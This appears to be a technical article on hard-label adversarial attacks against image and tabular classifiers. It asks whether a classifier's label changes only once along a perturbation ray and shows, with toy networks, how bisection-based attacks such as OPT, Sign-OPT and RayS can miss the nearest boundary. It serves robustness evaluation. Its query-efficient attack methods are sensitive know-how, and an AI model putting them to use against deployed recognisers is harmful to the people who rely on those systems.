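# Does a neural network's label change only once along a perturbation direction?

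## What a single boundary along a direction means

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a machine-learning classifier output the wrong label. Researchers run attacks on image classifiers largely to measure how fragile they are, and a classifier is fragile if a tiny change is enough to make it fail. Many attacks move the image in a straight line along a fixed direction and record how far it travelled before the label changed. That distance describes the whole line only if the label doesn't change again farther along, and nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this.

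### Classifiers, perturbations and attacks

A classifier computes one score per class for each input and labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The inputs with the same label form that class's decision region. An input lies on a decision boundary when its two highest scores tie. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) uses essentially these definitions to study the geometry of trained networks.

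An adversarial example for an input x is a second input x′ close to x that the network labels incorrectly. The distance between them is usually a norm of the difference x′ − x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates that changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed, and the inputs within ε of x form a ball around x. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label that the attacker chose in advance.

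*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives two common ways to measure this. An evaluator can fix the budget and find the highest loss anywhere in the ball, or set no budget and average, over many inputs, the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example. A popular fixed-budget measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly after a given attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) favours plotting robust accuracy over a range of budgets, since a single budget gives only one point on the curve.

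The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by ε accordingly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the point back into the ball whenever a step carries it outside. Adversarial training adds such perturbed inputs to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM images equally, and the error rate on FGSM versions of the MNIST handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

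FGSM and PGD need gradients, which require access to the inside of the network. A hard-label attack uses only the predicted class, without scores or gradients. Cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only this class, according to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The class gives an attacker little to optimise, because it stays constant under small changes to the input and then jumps. But the distance to the jump is a real number that the attacker can estimate from label queries alone. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, therefore search for the direction in which this distance is smallest.

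### Rays, margins and crossings

For an input x with original label y and a direction d, the ray is the set of points x + t·d with t ≥ 0. The size of the perturbation is t times the length of d in the chosen norm, so it equals t when d has length 1. This scaling matters when comparing attacks. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only among directions whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates, t = 0.03 along such a direction gives a perturbation of 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 1.66 in the ℓ2 norm.

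The margin function reduces the behaviour of all the scores along the ray to one curve:

m(t) = (score of class y at x + t·d) − (highest other score at x + t·d)

The score difference is positive where the network keeps the original label and negative where another class scores higher. A hard-label attacker can observe only its sign. For targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues use a variant, the highest score among the non-target classes minus the target's score, which is negative when the target scores highest.

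A crossing is a distance at which the label changes from the original class to another, or back. The first-crossing distance g(d) is the smallest distance along direction d at which the label stops being the original one. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example along the direction, and Chen and Gu call it the "decision boundary radius". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write it as a minimum, while Xu and colleagues use an infimum and set it to +∞ if the ray contains no adversarial point. The infimum is more careful because, if ties go to the original class, the point at the crossing keeps its original label and there is no smallest distance at which the label is different.

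None of these definitions restricts what happens after the first crossing, so g(d) is well defined however many times the label changes. The difficulty is computing it from a limited number of queries. The usual shortcuts rely on a stronger condition, the single-crossing property, which holds when the label leaves the original class at most once within the range searched and does not return. When the property fails, the ray has a re-entry, a return to the original label at a larger distance. It then contains at least one adversarial interval, an unbroken stretch where the label differs from the original, that ends before the range does. In an untargeted attack, changes between two wrong labels do not violate the property.

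The single-crossing property holds for every direction from x exactly when the original class's region is star-shaped around x, meaning that the straight segment from x to any point of the region stays inside the region. If the region is star-shaped, no ray from x can leave it and re-enter at a point z, because the segment from x to z would then contain a point outside the region. Conversely, if no ray from x re-enters the region, then the ray through any point z of the region cannot have left before reaching z, so the whole segment from x to z lies inside. For images, the equivalence applies within the allowed input range, usually pixel values between 0 and 1.

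Star-shapedness is a weaker condition than convexity and a stronger one than connectedness. A convex region contains the segment between any two of its points, so it is star-shaped around every one of them. A connected region is all in one piece, but it need not be star-shaped. A horseshoe, for example, is connected, but a ray from one arm to the other leaves it and comes back. Fawzi and colleagues found evidence that trained networks have connected regions that are not convex, which does not settle whether those regions are star-shaped. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) call one class region star-shaped, but they checked segments between test images, some pairs of which needed a path with bends, and did not follow every ray from a single point.

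### Affine classifiers

The idea of one boundary per direction comes most naturally from affine classifiers, which give each class j a score of w_j·x + b_j. For any class y and each other class j, the inputs on which y outscores j form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat surface. The region labeled y is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex. A ray that starts at a point x in this region and leaves it therefore cannot return, because if a farther point on the ray were also in the region, every point between the two would be too.

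The margin function gives the same result in one dimension. Each score changes at a constant rate along the ray, so y's lead over each rival is a straight line in t. The margin is the minimum of these lines, so its slope never increases as t grows. Once the margin has fallen from a positive value to zero, it keeps falling.

Affine scores also yield a formula for g(d). A rival j gains on y at the rate (w_j − w_y)·d. If that rate is positive, j catches up at the distance

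t_j = (score of y at x − score of j at x) / ((w_j − w_y)·d)

and g(d) is the smallest t_j over all rivals that catch up at all. Liu and colleagues use the one-rival version in the theory behind their attack, under an explicit assumption that the boundary is locally linear. In that picture the distance equals the perpendicular distance to the boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between d and the perpendicular, so a direction 60 degrees off has to travel twice as far. The assumption supplies the formula, and if one extends it along the whole ray it also rules out a second crossing.

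Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave too linearly. They also pointed out that for logistic regression, a two-class affine model, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball exactly. An affine model can be a decent guide to a network's behaviour close to x, but the single-crossing property concerns the entire range searched, which may extend far beyond the neighbourhood where a linear approximation is accurate.

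Even for an affine classifier, the guarantee of a single boundary requires a straight path. Image attacks have to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues do this by bounding the search distance. Chen and Gu clip each pixel and treat the clipping as part of the model, which bends the path as soon as one pixel hits its limit. Take a two-pixel image with values p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the direction (1, 1), and an affine margin 1.65 − 2p + q. The margin starts at 0.05 and reaches zero at t = 0.05. At t = 0.1 the first pixel stops at 1, but the second keeps rising, so the margin starts to increase. The original label returns after t = 0.15, even though its region is convex, because the clipped path is not straight.

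Targeted attacks lose the guarantee even without clipping. Suppose three classes have scores 0, t − 1 and 2t − 3 along a ray, with class 0 the original. Class 1 overtakes class 0 at t = 1, and class 2 overtakes class 1 at t = 2. The original label disappears permanently at t = 1, as guaranteed, but an attacker targeting class 1 succeeds only between t = 1 and t = 2. A test at t = 3 returns class 2 and doesn't reveal that class 1 lies nearer. The targeted margin, which is the highest non-target score minus the target score, is now a maximum of straight lines, so its curve bends upwards. It starts at 1, falls to −0.5 at t = 1.5 and returns to 1 at t = 3.

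Bisection is still safe here for a targeted attack if the attacker already has a point on the ray with the target label. It takes an interval whose two ends have different labels and halves it repeatedly, each time keeping a half whose ends still differ. Suppose the target is class 1, the known point is at t = 1.8, and the attacker checks only whether each tested point is labeled class 1. The target's region is convex too, so it covers a single unbroken stretch of the ray, which includes 1.8. Between 0 and 1.8 the result therefore switches from no to yes exactly once, and bisection closes in on that switch at t = 1. An attacker can get such an endpoint by aiming the ray at a known image from the target class. With a neural network, the target region may not be convex, so this argument no longer holds.

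### A small network with three crossings

It takes very little to break the property in the untargeted case. A ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider the margin function

m(t) = 1 − 2t + 4·ReLU(t − 1) − 4·ReLU(t − 2)

Up to t = 1, both ReLU terms are zero and the margin falls with slope −2. Between 1 and 2, the first term is active and the slope is +2. After 2, the second term cancels the first term's slope, so the margin falls with slope −2 again. The margin is 1, −1, 1 and −1 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it crosses zero at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The label is therefore wrong between 0.5 and 1.5, returns to the original between 1.5 and 2.5, and is wrong again beyond 2.5. A two-class network with a single input t has this margin if one score equals m(t) and the other is fixed at 0. For t ≥ 0, the network needs only three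 hidden ReLU units.

The first-crossing distance is 0.5, regardless of the curve's shape beyond that point. The affine formula gives this distance correctly from the scores and slopes at t = 0, but extrapolating those slopes gives the wrong scores from t = 1 onwards. Whether the label changes only once also depends on the range searched. There is one crossing at distances below 1.5 and three at distances up to 3, and which of the three a bisection returns depends on where it starts.

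### Three statements about larger perturbations

It seems obvious that a larger perturbation should do more damage. That thought covers three separate statements, only one of which is always true.

One is the single-crossing property, which means that once the label changes along a ray, it stays changed at every larger distance. The small network above violates this property.

Another claim is that if the ball of radius ε around x contains an adversarial example, so does every larger ball around x. This is true of any classifier, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Robust accuracy against a perfect attack, one that finds an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one, therefore can't rise as the budget ε grows.

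A larger budget does not always make a given attack succeed more often, because a real attack tests only a few points of the ball. FGSM tests only one, which moves outwards as ε grows. On the small network, FGSM started at t = 0 steps to t = ε, because the loss rises as the margin falls.

| Budget ε | Margin at t = ε | FGSM succeeds? | Adversarial example in the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | no | no |
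| 1 | −1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | no | yes |
| 3 | −1 | yes | yes |

At a budget of 2, FGSM's single step passes over the adversarial interval. PGD with steps of 0.3 would instead move to about t = 1, where the gradient reverses, and oscillate around that point with a wrong label under any budget of 2 or more. An attacker using FGSM could also try smaller steps and keep any that succeed, which guarantees that the success rate never falls as the budget grows.

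Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that an attack's success rate rises with the perturbation budget, and to suspect the attack if it does not. The table supports this advice. At a budget of 2, the attack fails even though adversarial examples lie well inside the ball, so an evaluator would be wrong to take the failure as evidence of robustness.

Reported attack success does not always rise with the perturbation budget. In tests on medical-imaging models, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) increased the budget 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, and average success hardly changed. For convolutional networks, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full access to the model, and between 75.5% and 79.0% in the black-box setting. The white-box figures may have been close to a ceiling at the smallest budget, but the black-box figures had room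 to rise and barely did. Re-entry could produce this plateau if a larger step newly fools about as many images as it overshoots. Perturbations that transfer poorly at every size could also produce it, and average success over images is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

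## Finding a boundary point by label queries

Each label query along a direction d gives a hard-label attacker the sign of the margin function at one distance. The attacker wants to find the first-crossing distance g(d) with as few queries as possible, because an attack may measure it along thousands of directions.

### Bisection

Bisection starts with an interval whose near end has the original label and whose far end has a different one. The near end is usually the input itself, at t = 0. Each step queries the midpoint, which becomes the new near end if it has the original label and the new far end otherwise. Every step halves the interval and leaves its ends with different labels, so the label must still change somewhere between them.

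Bisection shrinks an interval of length L to a tolerance τ in log2(L/τ) queries, rounded up. With L = 4 and τ = 0.001, this takes 12 queries. Halving the tolerance adds one query. Lecture notes from the University of Arkansas give the same count and call bisection "terribly near-sighted" because it uses only a function's sign, but a hard-label attacker has no other information to use.

Suppose the classifier always gives the same label to the same input. (If its answers are partly random, a single misleading one can make bisection discard the wrong half.) The far end of the final interval then has a wrong label, so it is an adversarial example, and it lies within τ of a crossing from the original class to another. Its distance is at least g(d), because no distance below g(d) gives a wrong label. An attack that reports the far end therefore never overstates a direction's vulnerability, but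 it can greatly understate it.

The overestimate occurs because bisection discards all distances shorter than t when the label at t is the original one. This is justified only if the ray has the single-crossing property, since otherwise the label may be wrong at some shorter distance. A wrong label at t guarantees that g(d) is at most t on any ray.

On the small three-ReLU network, whose label changes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, bisection goes wrong at its first step. The margin is 1 at t = 0 and −3 at t = 4, so bisection can start on that interval. It tests t = 2, finds the original label and discards everything below 2, including the whole adversarial interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The next test, at t = 3, gives a wrong label. The only crossing between 2 and 3 is at 2.5, so bisection converges there, at five times the true first distance of 0.5, however fine the tolerance.

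The boundary point that bisection finds depends on the far end in a way that has little to do with the network. With a far end of 2.8, the first test is at 1.4, which has a wrong label, and bisection finds 0.5. With a far end of 3.2, the first test is at 1.6, just past the point where the original label returns, and bisection finds 2.5. Every far end between 3 and 5 gives 2.5, and every far end between 5 and 6 gives 0.5. With a far end of 2, both ends have the original label, so bisection cannot start, although half of the interval is adversarial.

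Bisection cannot end at 1.5, whatever the far end, because the label there changes from wrong to original as t grows, and bisection always keeps the original label at its near end. *The Bisection Method* (Benjamin, 1987) proves the general version for a continuous function with 2N − 1 simple roots, meaning points where it crosses zero. If the roots are numbered from the near end, bisection has probability zero of ending at an even-numbered one. If they are also independent and uniformly distributed over the interval, it ends at each of the N odd-numbered roots with probability 1/N. Bisection would then find g(d) half the time on a ray with three crossings and a third of the time on a ray with five.

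Those odds depend on the uniform distribution, and a trained network's crossings may be arranged quite differently. Bisection can separate the first crossing from later ones only if it tests at least one point inside the first adversarial interval. If that interval is short and the label is wrong again over a long stretch farther out, most choices of far end will miss the first interval.

Attacks nevertheless use plain bisection. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), for example, describes a hard-label attack that bisects the whole segment between the input and an adversarial point, without scanning it first, and stops on the adversarial side. The attack library Foolbox has two attacks that lower an image's contrast, one using binary search and the other linear search, and its documentation describes both as finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. Both search along the same ray, because lowering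 the contrast moves every pixel towards the same grey, but they can give different results if the ray has a re-entry.

### Scanning outward first

A coarse scan tests the distances α, 2α, 3α, ... until the label changes. If the change appears at iα, the attacker bisects between (i − 1)α and iα. Cheng and colleagues use this procedure, which they call a fine-grained search followed by a binary search, to measure the distance to the boundary along their attack's starting direction. They note that the scan has an upper limit if the direction points at an image from another class, because the label must have changed by the time the scan reaches that image.

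On the small network, a scan with a step of 1 finds a wrong label on its first test, at t = 1. Bisection between 0 and 1 then gives the correct distance, 0.5. A scan with a step of 2 finds the original label at t = 2 and a wrong label at t = 4. Bisection between 2 and 4 then gives 2.5 again.

The difference lies in the width of the first adversarial interval, which is 1 here. Any interval wider than α must contain a test point, because it can't fit between two neighbouring ones. All tests before the first adversarial interval return the original label, so if that interval is wider than α, the scan stops inside it. The stretch passed to bisection then contains exactly one crossing, at g(d), and bisection is sure to find it. (An interval exactly α wide escapes only if test points fall on both of its edges and ties go to the original class.)

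A scan therefore works without the single-crossing property as long as the first adversarial interval is wider than the step α, however many times the label changes after that. If the test points fall at random relative to a narrower interval of width w, the scan hits it with probability w/α, so a step of 2 would have had a 50% chance of hitting the interval from 0.5 to 1.5.

An attacker who sees only labels cannot know how wide the first interval is. However small the step, a thinner adversarial interval could lie undetected between two test points. A bound on how fast the scores can change along the ray could rule this out, but it requires information about the network that label queries don't provide.

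Smaller steps also require more queries. The table shows how many queries each search needs on the small network to reach a tolerance of 0.001, with ties assigned to the original class. The count for plain bisection includes one query to check the label at t = 4.

| Search | Queries before bisection | Interval bisected | Result | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bisection | 1 | 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 13 |
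| Scan, step 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 13 |
| Scan, step 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Scan, step 0.1 | 6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Scan, step 0.01 | 51 | 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.5 | 55 |

The scan needs few queries here because the first crossing is close to the input. It uses roughly g(d)/α + log2(α/τ) queries in total, and the first term soon dominates as the crossing gets farther away. If the label changed only once, at 2.5, a scan with a step of 0.01 would need 255 queries to find a distance that plain bisection finds in 13. On a ray with no adversarial point up to t = 4, the same scan would use 400 queries and find nothing. Halving the step roughly doubles the number of queries in the scan, whereas halving bisection's tolerance adds one query, so an attacker needs far fewer queries to measure the distance to a crossing very precisely than to be confident that the crossing is the first.

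### Starting from the previous distance

The attack by Cheng and colleagues scans outwards from the input only at the start, because scanning along every direction would use most of its queries. Each time the attack estimates how to improve the current direction, it averages over 20 random directions and has to find the distance to the boundary along each one. These directions differ only slightly from the current one, so their distances should be close to the distance just measured. After the initial scan, the attack therefore uses a local search (Algorithm 1 in the paper) that starts at the previous distance v.

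The search first tests the distance v along the new direction. If the label there is still the original one, the boundary seems to have moved outwards, so the search increases the distance by 1% at a time until the label is wrong. If the label at v is wrong, the search decreases the distance by 1% at a time until the original label returns. In either case, it then bisects between v and the last distance tested, and returns the end with the wrong label.

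This method takes few queries when the boundary has barely moved. Suppose the previous distance v was 2.48 and the crossing is now at 2.5. The search finds the original label at 2.48 and a wrong label at 2.505, and bisection needs 5 more queries to reach a tolerance of 0.001, for a total of 7. If the boundary has moved a long way, the search takes more 1% steps. Bisection also takes more queries, because the search keeps v as one end of the interval and so leaves a wider interval to bisect.

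This procedure does not check whether v was the first crossing. Suppose a scan with too large a step has given the attack a starting distance of 2.5 on the small network. The attack then turns the ray slightly, which moves the three crossings to 0.4, 1.6 and 2.46. The local search finds wrong labels at 2.5 and 2.475 and the original label at about 2.450. Bisection then locates the crossing at 2.46, after 9 queries in total. The attack records a small improvement, from 2.5 to 2.46, even though the first crossing in the new direction is at 0.4.

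The same thing can happen at every later turn. To reach the inner boundary from the outer one, the search would have to step over the stretch between them that has the original label. That stretch is 0.86 long, and a 1% step at a distance of 2.5 covers only 0.025. The attack can still reach the inner boundary if it turns the ray far enough for the stretch to disappear. All distances beyond 0.4 would then have a wrong label, and the search would shrink from 2.5 to the first crossing in a little over 180 steps. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the decision region and on where the attack turns the ray. The attack does not favor such turns, because it measures progress only by the outer distance.

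Even after a good start, the local search can lose the first crossing. Suppose the first adversarial interval is thin, from 0.5 to 0.504, and the attack has correctly measured 0.5. A slight turn of the direction moves the interval to between 0.494 and 0.498. The label at 0.5 is now the original one, so the search moves outwards, away from the interval, until it meets another one. The measured distance increases even though the true distance has decreased. The outward steps can also skip thin intervals, since they are sure to hit only those wider than about 1% of their distance from the input.

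Cheng and colleagues prove that their attack approaches a stationary point, a direction where g is locally flat, provided that g is smooth and the search computes it with a small enough error. The proof assumes that the computed distance is within the bisection tolerance of g(d). But if the search finds the outer boundary at 2.46, the error is 2.06, and a finer tolerance will not reduce it. The attack may still converge, because the distance to the outer boundary may also vary smoothly with the direction, but it would then be minimising that distance instead of g.

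### The Sign-OPT footnote

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor attack that minimises the same distance with fewer queries. In the main text, each step of the binary search uses the label at a tested distance to determine whether the boundary is nearer or farther away. An original label doesn't always mean that the boundary is farther away, although a wrong label does mean that it is nearer. According to a footnote to that description, binary search works only "in a small local region", and in the more general case the attacker also needs the fine-grained search.

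The footnote does not specify how small the region has to be. On the small network, bisection is safe on the interval from 0 to 1.4 because it contains only the first crossing. The interval from 2.4 to 2.6 is much smaller, but bisection there finds a later crossing at 2.5. A small interval therefore helps only if it contains the first crossing. Adding a fine-grained search does not guarantee the correct distance either, because the search can miss the first adversarial interval if that interval is narrower than the step.

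Cheng, Singh and colleagues say that one distance measurement takes tens of queries, in line with the totals in the table. Their attack saves queries mainly by measuring fewer distances, since it needs only one query to test whether a nearby direction is better than the current one. To choose a starting direction, it measures the distance along 100 random directions and keeps the one with the shortest distance.

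Choosing the direction with the shortest measured distance from 100 candidates reduces the harm from a poor scan. A measured distance can be too long, but it can't be too short by more than the tolerance, so the attack will tend to avoid directions on which the search missed a nearby adversarial interval. But if adversarial intervals close to the input are so thin that nearly every scan misses them, the attack will probably begin at a later crossing, and the local search may keep it there.

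### A search for tabular data

Searches that first expand and then bisect are still in use. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) apply one to tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers and categories, such as a credit card application. Their attack ranks the features with SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction, and concentrates its changes on the highest-ranked ones. It makes random changes within a growing radius until the model's label is wrong. It then takes the last point with the original label, u, and the first adversarial point, v, and bisects the segment between them until the gap is below a tolerance τ. The number of bisection steps grows with log(1/τ), as it does on a ray.

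The expansion resembles a coarse scan, but each test uses a new random change, so u and v usually lie in different directions from the input x. Each test checks only one point at its radius, so the attack can pass many adversarial points before it draws one. The scan's guarantee about intervals wider than the step therefore does not apply.

For continuous features, the adversarial point that bisection returns is a first crossing on its own ray from x, up to the tolerance, if the original class's region is star-shaped around x. Bisection ends with a point of the original class very close to the returned point, and star-shapedness means that the whole segment from x to that original-class point lies in the region. The returned point is a first crossing even if the segment between u and v crosses the boundary several times. Without star-shapedness, the ray may already have passed through an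 adversarial interval before reaching the returned point.

After bisection, the attack moves features one at a time back towards their original values, and keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. This can shorten the perturbation, and Kazoom and colleagues call the result locally minimal. But the refinement can get stuck at an outer boundary, much as the 1% search does, because it can cross a stretch of inputs with the original label only in a single move.

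Kazoom and colleagues report targeted success rates between 95.37% and 100% in tests on eight models and five datasets, with at most ten iterations per input. An attack can achieve such rates without finding a nearest boundary, because any point with the target label counts as a success unless the evaluator limits its distance from the input. The results table lists success rates and average iterations but no perturbation sizes, so readers cannot tell from it how often a closer adversarial point existed.

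## Comparing directions by their distance to the boundary

A hard-label attack has to choose a direction as well as find the boundary along it. The attacks described here all look for the direction with the smallest first-crossing distance g(d), and they compare hundreds or thousands of directions in the process. Bisection takes ten or more queries per direction. Newer attacks avoid most of those queries by using a single label to check whether the boundary along a new direction is nearer than the best distance so far.

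### What one label proves

Suppose the best direction so far has a measured distance of r, and an attacker queries the point at distance r along a new direction d. If the label there is wrong, then g(d) ≤ r for any classifier, by the same reasoning as at a midpoint in bisection.

If the point at distance r along the new direction d still has the original label, we can conclude that g(d) > r, and so that d is worse, only if the single-crossing property holds. We call this inference the unchanged-label inference.

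Suppose x is at the origin of a plane with three adversarial regions: a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (2, 0), the half-plane where the first coordinate is 5 or more, and a third region well away from the horizontal axis. Along the positive horizontal axis, the label is wrong from 1.5 to 2.5, original from there to 5, and wrong again from 5 onwards. The attacker has already found a direction that reaches the third region at a distance of 3. The attacker then tests the horizontal axis at radius 3, gets the original label and drops the axis as the worse direction, even though its true distance is 1.5, half of the best so far.

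A wrong label cannot mislead an attacker in this way. An attack that switches direction only after finding a wrong label at the current best distance therefore never makes its result worse, though it can miss better directions.

### OPT and the slope of the distance

Cheng and colleagues treat g as the height of a landscape over all directions and walk downhill. Their attack, which later papers call OPT, cannot read the slope of g from labels, so it estimates the slope from finite differences. It measures the distance along the current direction θ and along a slightly turned one, θ + βu, where u is a random vector and β = 0.005. The estimate is

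ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

The attack averages 20 such estimates, chooses a step size η by trial and replaces θ with θ − ηĝ. If turning towards u increases the distance to the boundary, the update turns away from u, and a larger change in distance makes it turn further.

OPT does not rank directions by single labels, but each of its distance measurements relies on inferring from an unchanged label that the boundary is farther along the direction. It makes this inference in both the local search and the bisection that follows.

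On ImageNet images and the network ResNet-50, OPT's perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries. An earlier attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary, averaged 3.77 after about 261,000. The white-box C&W attack, which uses gradients, averaged 1.94. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 0.145 for OPT, 0.150 for the random walk and 0.101 for C&W. At least some images therefore had much closer adversarial examples than the ones OPT found. OPT could have missed them by finding later crossings instead of the first, or by stopping in a local minimum of the true g. Average perturbation sizes are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

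Cheng and colleagues prove that OPT reaches a nearly flat point of g within a number of iterations proportional to n/δ², where n is the number of input coordinates and δ² bounds the average squared slope. The proof assumes that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, so a small turn of the direction changes the slope of g by at most a fixed multiple of that turn. They also give a bound proportional to n²/δ³ under a weaker assumption, which lets the slope change abruptly but limits the change in g itself to a fixed multiple of the turn.

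Their introduction describes the condition as smoothness of the boundary. But the disc and the half-plane both have perfectly smooth boundaries, and g violates both assumptions. A ray at an angle φ to the axis meets the disc if sin φ ≤ 0.25, which is the case up to about 14.5 degrees. Its first crossing is then at

g = 2 cos φ − √(0.25 − 4 sin² φ)

This distance grows from 1.5 on the axis to about 1.94 at the edge of the disc. A ray at a slightly larger angle misses the disc and reaches the half-plane at a distance of 5/cos φ, about 5.16. An arbitrarily small turn past this edge therefore changes g by more than 3.2.

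The stronger assumption can fail even without re-entry. For an affine classifier with three classes, the slope of g jumps at any direction where the nearest rival class changes. The weaker assumption allows jumps in slope, but no version of the theorem covers a jump in g itself.

OPT behaves differently at the jump depending on which side it approaches from. At 14.4 degrees, the ray still meets the disc, at a distance of 1.89, but it misses if turned outwards by 0.005 radians (about 0.29 degrees). The local search then finds the original label at 1.89 and increases the distance in 1% steps, using about 100 queries, until it reaches the half-plane at 5.17. The finite difference gives a slope of roughly 657, over a thousand times the slope at 5 degrees. Halving β would roughly double the estimate.

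If OPT starts at 14.6 degrees, where the true distance is 5.17, and turns inwards by the same amount, the ray meets the disc again, at 1.86. But the local search starts at 5.17, where the label is wrong, steps back by 1% to a point with the original label, and settles on the edge of the half-plane at 5.16. OPT therefore misses the jump when it turns inwards, although it registers the jump when it turns outwards. If it started at 30 degrees, it would move to the axis and stop at a measured distance of 5, a smooth minimum of 5/cos φ, although the true distance in that direction is 1.5.

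### Sign-OPT's single query

Cheng, Singh and colleagues keep the landscape but replace each finite difference with its sign, which takes one query. They test the current distance g(θ) along the turned direction θ + βu. A wrong label gives a sign of −1, meaning that the boundary has come nearer, and an original label gives +1, meaning that it has moved away. With Q random vectors, the estimate is

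ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign(g(θ + βu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q

and the update is again θ ← θ − ηĝ. Liu and colleagues put the usual number of vectors at 200. After each update, the attack measures the new distance with OPT's local search.

If the current distance is a true first crossing, a sign of −1 is never mistaken. A sign of +1 relies on inferring from an unchanged label that the boundary is farther away. If that inference is wrong, the method loses a candidate and the update also turns the direction away from the nearer boundary. Cheng, Singh and colleagues also describe a variant, SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector consistent with all the signs. A mistaken sign in SVM-OPT becomes a constraint the solution must meet, whereas in Sign-OPT it is only one of many signs that contribute to the update.

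The inference is fairly safe for small turns. In the disc example, the label along the 10-degree ray is wrong at distances from 1.61 to 2.33. Turning the ray by one degree either way moves the near end of that interval by about 0.03 and leaves the interval at least 0.64 wide, so a query at 1.61 along the turned ray gives the correct sign. The sign would be wrong only if the whole first adversarial interval on the turned ray lay below the tested distance, which requires a thin interval or a large turn. The inference is no longer safe if the measured distance belongs to a later crossing. At 10 degrees, the half-plane begins at 5.08, and an attack that starts from this value gets signs that depend only on the edge of the half-plane.

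The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT also assumes that the gradient of g changes at a limited rate, and it further assumes a fixed upper limit on the gradient's size. The disc example has no such limit, because the slope rises from about 0.57 at 5 degrees to about 18 at 14.4 degrees and grows without bound towards the disc's edge, before the jump.

In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks and usually ended with a smaller perturbation.

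### RayS and its fast check

Chen and Gu's attack, RayS, doesn't use slopes. It searches only the sign vectors, the directions whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. They chose these because FGSM always ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, and earlier experiments had found most PGD solutions there too. This makes the search discrete, with 2ⁿ possible directions for an input with n coordinates.

RayS starts from the vector of all ones and flips the signs of one block of coordinates at a time. The blocks are first the whole vector, then its halves, then its quarters, and so on down to single coordinates. For each flipped vector, the attack makes one query at the best radius so far, which Chen and Gu call a fast check. If the label is wrong, RayS bisects between zero and that radius and adopts the new vector if the resulting radius is smaller. If the label is unchanged, RayS drops the vector immediately.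 Chen and Gu justify this by saying that the vector's distance to the boundary "can only be worse" than the current best.

The fast check relies directly on the unchanged-label inference, and the bisection uses the inference again at every midpoint with the original label. Unlike Sign-OPT's turns, the flips can be large. Early in the search, a flip reverses half of all the coordinates, so the new ray passes through quite different images, and the position of the old boundary is weak evidence about the width of any adversarial interval on the new ray. The initial bisection can also cover a long range, up to a change of 1 in every pixel, where clipping has turned every colour value into 0 or 1. For an attack with a budget of 0.05, that is 20 times the budget.

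Chen and Gu prove that the basic version of RayS, which flips one coordinate at a time, ends at a local optimum if it has enough queries. A local optimum is a sign vector whose distance to the boundary no single flip can reduce. They argue by contradiction that if a single flip could reduce the distance, the attack would have found it when it went through all the coordinates, so it could not have stopped.

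The argument fails if the fast check rejects that neighbour. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the label changes once along (1, 1), at 3, but along (1, −1) it is wrong from 1.6 to 2.4 and again from 5. Once RayS has reached (1, 1), it tests (1, −1) at radius 3, finds the original label and rejects the direction. It does the same on every later pass. The final vector therefore has a distance of 3, although flipping one sign would reduce it to 1.6. The theorem holds under the single-crossing property, up to the bisection's tolerance.

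### Two directions at one radius

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (preprint 2024, AAAI 2025), in *ADBA*, removed the bisection as well. The name stands for "approximation decision boundary approach", because the attack compares directions at a convenient radius without locating the boundary on any of them.

ADBA keeps a best direction and a radius r at which that direction gives a wrong label. In each round, it creates two candidate directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks, one at a time, and queries both at r. If both give the original label, ADBA keeps the old direction. If only one gives a wrong label, that candidate becomes the new best direction and r stays the same. If both give wrong labels, ADBA tries a smaller radius. It then lowers the radius whenever both labels are wrong and raises it whenever both are original, until only one is wrong. The candidate with the wrong label becomes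 the new best direction, and that radius becomes the new r.

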